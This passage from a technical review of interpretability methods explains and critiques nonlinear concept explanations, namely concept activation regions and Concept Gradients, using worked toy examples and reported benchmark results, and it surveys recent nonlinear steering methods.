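If stripes shift activations one way for a horse and another way for a sofa, no single vector describes both shifts. An analyst can instead represent the concept by a region of activation space, or by a function whose slope varies across that space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) developed the region-based approach, and Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023) developed the function-based one in *Concept Gradients*. Such methods are still uncommon. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), a review, calls vectors the standard and lists only a few exceptions.

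### Regions built from similarity

A concept activation region (CAR) is the part of activation space where examples with the concept are more common than examples without it, and it can consist of several separate pieces. Crabbé and van der Schaar assume only that two examples with nearby activations, in a well-populated part of the space, either both have the concept or both lack it.

They measure closeness with a kernel, a function κ of two activations that grows with their similarity. Their usual choice, the Gaussian kernel, equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards zero with distance. The concept density at an activation a is its average similarity to the concept set minus its average similarity to the reference set:

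ρ(a) = (1/n) Σ κ(a, pᵢ) − (1/n) Σ κ(a, qᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the activations of the n concept examples and the qᵢ those of the n references.

In the four-animal layout, the striped animals are the tiger at (1, 1) and the zebra at (−1, −1), and the plain ones are the lion at (1, −1) and the cow at (−1, 1). Suppose there is one example of each animal and the kernel is exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two activations. The tiger then has a similarity of 1 to itself, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 to the zebra, and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 to both the lion and the cow. The density at the tiger is therefore (1 + 0.135)/2 − 0.368 ≈ 0.20. It is also 0.20 at the zebra, and −0.20 at the lion and the cow. The density is positive wherever a₁ and a₂ have the same sign, so the region for "striped" consists of two opposite quarters of the plane.

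With the simpler kernel κ(a, b) = a · b, the density becomes a · (μ₊ − μ₋), whose slope is the difference of means everywhere. In this layout the difference is zero, so the density is zero everywhere and cannot separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

Calculating the density requires comparing an activation with every example. To define the region, Crabbé and van der Schaar train an SVM with the same kernel. Its score is also a sum of similarities, but each example has its own weight, and examples with zero weight need no comparison. The region contains all activations with a positive score. In the layout, symmetry gives the four animals equal weights, so the SVM finds the same two quarters.

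The kernel has to suit the data. In a test on handwritten digits, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that one kernel classified every training example correctly but did worse than the Gaussian kernel on held-out ones. Accuracy stopped improving at about 200 examples per set.

The TCAR score of a class is the share of its inputs whose activations lie in the region. In the layout, "striped" has a TCAR score of 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows.

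Applying an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients to the density ρ, instead of to a logit, also produces a saliency map for a concept. On photographs of birds, the maps for a striped back and a solid back had a correlation of −0.86, as expected for opposite properties of the same body part. Some maps for the breast also highlighted pixels outside the breast.

### A function instead of a vector

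Concept Gradient (CG) uses a differentiable function g(a) that estimates how strongly the concept is present in an activation a. Its score measures how fast the logit rises as g rises. If the activation has only one dimension, the chain rule gives this rate as the logit's derivative divided by g's. For example, if the logit rises by 6 per unit of activation and g rises by 2, the logit rises by 3 per unit of g.

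With many axes, many different steps raise g by the same small amount ε. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest one, ε∇g/‖∇g‖², where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the gradient of g. The change in the logit is the dot product of this step with the logit's gradient, and dividing by ε gives

CG = ∇g(a) · ∇hₖ(a) / ‖∇g(a)‖².

If the logit depends on the activation only through the concept, so that hₖ(a) = φ(g(a)) for some function φ, then ∇hₖ = φ′∇g and CG equals φ′ exactly.

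In the four-animal layout, the function g = a₁a₂ is 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones, and its gradient is (a₂, a₁). The weights of each class's logit equal the class's coordinates, which gives:

| Class | Activation and logit's gradient | Gradient of g | CG for the class's own logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2/2 = 1 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 2/2 = 1 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −2/2 = −1 |
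| Cow | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | −2/2 = −1 |

More stripes raise the logits for tiger and zebra and lower those for lion and cow. No single direction could give all four answers.

If g is linear, with g(a) = w · a + b, its gradient is w everywhere and CG = w · ∇hₖ/‖w‖². This is the ordinary concept sensitivity divided by the length of w, so it has the same sign. Bai and colleagues score a whole class by the share of its inputs with a positive CG, which equals the TCAV score when g is linear.

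The extra division can matter when an analyst compares the sizes of concepts' effects. In an example by Bai and colleagues, a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, a hidden layer with activations a₁ = x₁/100 and a₂ = x₂, and the output 10a₁ + a₂, which equals 0.1x₁ + x₂. The concepts are the inputs, so their true effects are 0.1 and 1. In the hidden layer, the concepts are 100a₁ and a₂, with gradients (100, 0) and (0, 1). The CAVs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sensitivities along them are 10 and 1, which rank the concepts in the wrong order. CG gives the correct values, 0.1 and 1. The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the sensitivities, so it is 1 for both concepts.

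The correction works here because each concept has its own axis. Suppose instead that g = a₁ + a₂ and the logit is a₁, so that CG is 0.5. Multiplying the first axis by 10 and dividing the later weights on it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but CG falls to about 0.01, because the shortest step that raises g now lies mostly along the second axis, which doesn't affect the logit. Bai and colleagues list this dependence on the representation as a problem for future work.

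The shortest step may also differ from the change the concept causes in the activations. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, stripes raise the logit by 1, but the best linear detector, g = a₁ − a₂, gives a CG of (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. CG therefore has the same problem that Pahde and colleagues found in the weights of linear classifiers.

In practice, Bai and colleagues make g by copying the network under study and training the copy further to predict the concept. They freeze the copy's early layers and calculate CG at the last frozen layer. To choose that layer, they unfreeze layers one at a time, starting from the output, until the copy's accuracy on held-out images stops improving.

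### What the TCAR results measure

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV on networks that classify handwritten digits, normal and abnormal heartbeats, and 200 species of birds. For each class and concept, they calculated both scores at the layer before the output. They correlated each method's scores with the share of the class's examples that have the concept according to human labels.

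| Data | Concepts | Correlation, TCAR | Correlation, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4, such as "loop" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 4 kinds of abnormality | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 112, such as wing colours | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV indicated an association between the American crow and yellow wings that does not exist in the data. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks had learned the concepts as intended, despite the TCAV results.

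However, a TCAR score estimates the share of a class's examples that have the concept, which is the same share it was compared with. Suppose the region contains 90% of the examples that have the concept and 10% of those that lack it. A class in which a share p has the concept then gets a TCAR score of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The score is linear in p and rises with it, so the correlation across classes is exactly 1. A region with rates of 60% and 40% gives 0.4 + 0.2p, and the correlation is still 1. Only error rates that differ between classes can lower it. TCAV does not estimate this share, and many of its scores are 0 or 1 this close to the output. Its lower correlations therefore do not show that it measures influence badly.

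TCAR does not use the head, so replacing every weight after the chosen layer with a random number would not change its scores. Adebayo and colleagues found the same defect in some saliency maps. Like a completeness score, the TCAR score of "jersey" for basketball photographs would be high even if the network relied only on the ball. Bai and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that looking only at the output of the concept function ignores its relation to the prediction and may lead to explaining spurious correlations. TCAR leaves out TCAV's measurement of effects on predictions, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among the ways to make concept classifiers more causally relevant.

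One of Crabbé and van der Schaar's own tests points to this weakness. They altered images of digits slightly, in ways chosen to disturb the network's predictions as much as possible. The correlation between TCAR and the true shares was 0.99 with the original images and 0.90 when every image was altered. They interpret this as robustness, but if the changes flipped many predictions, a score that explains the predictions should have changed too.

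Their medical example has a similar limitation. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 men. Doctors calculate a cancer grade from 1 to 5 using two tissue scores. The network received these scores but not the grade. Classifiers could read each grade from the activations with 90–100% accuracy, and TCAR associated higher grades with death. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But a simple rule converts the two scores into the grade, so classifiers might be able to read it from an untrained network too, and the association with death is already in the data. The classifiers in this example also used a linear kernel, so a curved region was not necessary.

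TCAR is more useful as a measure of what a layer encodes, because regions detect concepts more accurately than linear classifiers do. But the advantage was small for the bird attributes on ResNet50: 89% accuracy against 87%.

Crabbé and van der Schaar do define a score that involves the head, although they report no experiments with it. The score treats the gradient of the density as a local CAV and takes its dot product with the gradient of the output. In the layout, the local CAV at the tiger is about (0.12, 0.12), and the sensitivity of the tiger logit is 0.23. At the lion, the sensitivity of the lion logit is −0.23. These signs are right, but the density measures resemblance to the examples, not the amount of the concept. The point (2, 2) is further from the plain animals than the tiger example is, but the density there falls with distance from the origin, so the local CAV points back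 towards the origin. The sensitivity of the tiger logit is −0.16, although a₁a₂ and the tiger logit both rise away from the origin.

### What the Concept Gradient results measure

In *Concept Gradient*, a preprint of the work on CG, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a problem with an exact answer. They trained a network on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1.65 and 1.65. The concepts were c₁ = sin(0.54x₁) and c₂ = sin(0.92x₂), and the correct output was 0.36c₁ + 0.23c₂, so the concepts' true effects are 0.36 and 0.23 for every input. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for CG and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer.

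This test favours CG partly because it penalizes CAVs for their units as well as for their straightness. A CAV has length one, so its sensitivity is the change in the output per unit of activation, while the true effects are per unit of concept. Both sine functions also rise throughout the range of inputs, so a CAV could have the right sign everywhere, and a TCAV score uses only the sign. The published version omits the test.

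The main experiment used the bird photographs, with the same 112 attributes. Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes by their importance for each image or species and checked how many of the attributes in the human labels appeared among the top 30. The published results for the best layer of each network are:

| Network | CAV, per image | CG, per image | TCAV, per species | CG, per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
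| Inception v3 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

A random ranking would find about 27% of the attributes, since 30/112 ≈ 0.27. The preprint reported about 0.98 for CG on all three networks, so these lower figures should replace the 2022 figures still in circulation.

The improvement comes from the nonlinear function, not the new denominator. On Inception v3, the score per image was 0.61 with CG's formula and 0.60 with the plain dot product of the two gradients. The copies also predicted the attributes more accurately than linear classifiers did, at about 79% versus 70–73%.

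As with TCAR, the human labels record which attributes a bird has, not which ones the network uses. An analyst could probably do well in this test by ignoring the logit and ranking the attributes by g's predicted probability that each is present. The labels were also the same for every image of a species, so a copy of the species classifier trained on them can predict "yellow wing" by recognizing the species that have yellow wings. Anything that makes a picture look more like one of those species then raises both that species' logit and g, so CG will tend to be positive even if the network doesn't use wing colour to classify the bird.

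This problem is clearer in a variant of CG in which Bai and colleagues calculated the effects of all the attributes jointly, measuring each one while the others stay fixed. In a small example, the output is x₁ + x₂ and the concepts are c₁ = x₁ and c₂ = x₁ + 0.1x₂. Taken separately, the concepts have similar effects, 1 and 1.09. But the output also equals −9c₁ + 10c₂, so the joint effects are −9 and 10. On the birds, the joint version placed only 41% of a species' attributes in its top 30, compared with 78% for the separate version. Bai and colleagues prefer the separate version because it agrees better with human labels. But a measure of influence should give a low score to an attribute that merely accompanies an influential one, and a method judged by human labels is marked down for doing so.

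A medical example gives mixed results. Bai and colleagues trained networks on the records of 1,700 heart attack patients, one to predict death and others to predict complications, and compared the scores with the medical literature. Chronic heart failure, which has a high death rate, scored 3.27 with CG and −1.26 with TCAV, here an average of sensitivities. Rupture of the heart muscle, which the literature describes as usually fatal, scored only 1.62 with CG but 6.52 with TCAV, the highest TCAV score for any complication. Even full agreement with the literature would show only that the scores are medically plausible.

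### Accurate functions with different gradients

CG depends on the gradient of g, but training only makes the values of g match the labels. Suppose the activations a₁ and a₂ are equal for every input, stripes raise both, and the logit is a₁. The functions g = a₁, g = a₂ and g = 2a₂ − a₁ then detect stripes equally well. But CG is 1 for a₁, 0 for a₂ and −0.2 for 2a₂ − a₁, while the true effect of stripes is 1. These three functions are all linear, and a flexible classifier is even less constrained, because its gradient can be wrong in a different way at every input.

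Bai and colleagues observed a large effect of this kind when they used CG, calculated at the input, with several concept functions to explain an Inception v3 network. When the concept function g had the same architecture as the network, the top 30 attributes included 87% of those in the labels. With ResNet50 or VGG16 as the concept function, the figures were 54% and 49%. Starting Inception v3 from general-purpose weights instead of the bird classifier's lowered the figure from 87% to 58%, although the concept function's accuracy fell only from 97% to 92%. These figures seem to come from a different set-up from the main results, so only the differences between them are informative. Bai and colleagues suggest that a concept function that differs from the network may use different information in the image. Copying the network reduces this risk, but it also makes the two gradients similar for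 reasons unrelated to the concept.

A curved function also may not solve the problem of the horse and the sofa, where stripes move the horse's activation from (0, 0) to (1, 2) and the sofa's from (0, 5) to (1, 3). The function g = a₁ fits all four labels but gives a CG of 1 for both objects, as the CAV did, when the true effects are 3 for the horse and −1 for the sofa. A function that equals 0.2a₁ + 0.4a₂ near the horse and 0.2a₁ − 0.4(a₂ − 5) near the sofa also fits all four labels, and it gives the correct effects. An analyst cannot tell from the labels alone which function is right, but could tell from pairs of inputs that differ only in their stripes, because these pairs show how the activation moves.

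The control with random labels is especially important for flexible classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a measure called selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real concept minus the accuracy on the random labels. A flexible classifier with 90% accuracy on the concept and 80% on the random labels has a selectivity of 10 percentage points. A linear classifier with 85% and 55% has a selectivity of 30 points, so its result is better evidence that the layer encodes the concept. For the bird attributes, the analyst would have to shuffle the labels species by species.

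Nonlinear probes sometimes score only slightly better than linear ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear probes with probes that had one hidden layer, using small models trained on artificial sequence tasks. In one test on a transformer, the nonlinear probe scored 0.969 and the linear probe 0.961. On another type of model, the nonlinear probe scored 0.852 and the linear probe 0.804. The nonlinear probe was generally worse on models with a different training objective.

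Testing the function by changing activations is not a complete safeguard either. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The researcher maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, changes the activations, and checks whether the outputs change as they would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. With such a map, a successful test provides no information about the network. They see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy.

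*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that the set of functions an analyst may choose from should stay the same when the activation space is rotated, stretched or shifted. Quadratic functions meet this requirement, since a function such as a₁a₂ is still quadratic after any of these changes. Gaussian kernels of a fixed width do not, because stretching an axis changes the distances between activations. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove only that their regions give the same explanations after changes that preserve all distances, such as rotations. TCAV with a linear SVM also has this property, because the CAV and the gradient rotate together.

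### Local directions in newer work

Most nonlinear methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to steer a generative model (change its output by changing its activations) rather than score concepts. They are still relevant because successful steering is evidence that a change in the activations affects the output.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) detects concepts in language models with recursive feature machines, a nonlinear kernel method. To find the directions that matter, the method takes the gradient of g at each example, multiplies each pair of its components to form a table, and averages the tables. For g = a₁a₂ and the four animals, the average is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so g changes equally in every direction and one vector cannot represent the concept. Opposite gradients would cancel if the method averaged the gradients directly, but they do not cancel in this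 average. To steer the model, the method still adds a fixed vector at each layer.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) tests whether the best direction varies. It divides the examples without a trait into clusters and computes a separate difference of means between each cluster and the matching examples with the trait. Many of these local directions differed greatly from the overall direction. Part of the variation may come from the clustering. If the examples in a cluster are unusual by chance, their matches tend to be less unusual, which changes the local direction even if the trait has the same direction everywhere. The method steers in a curved coordinate system derived from a kernel, so the change depends on the starting point.

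In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns image generators, a concept is a curved path γ through activation space. A learned function estimates an activation's position z on the path, and strengthening the concept by α changes the activation by

γ(z + α) − γ(z).

If the path is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the change is αw for every input, as in ordinary steering. On the circle of weekdays, the step from one day to the next is different for each day. An analyst could also use the path to measure influence by recording the logit before and after such a step. *MetaSteer* (2026) learns a nonlinear change that depends on the context, without first fitting a path.

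*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that, in four models, the directions that made a concept more likely in the output varied substantially between contexts. A concept could also be strongly represented and still be a poor means of steering the output. Removing directions that predicted the concept but had little effect on the output improved steering by a median of 29%, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. An analyst who selected the concept function g for its accuracy alone would have kept those directions.
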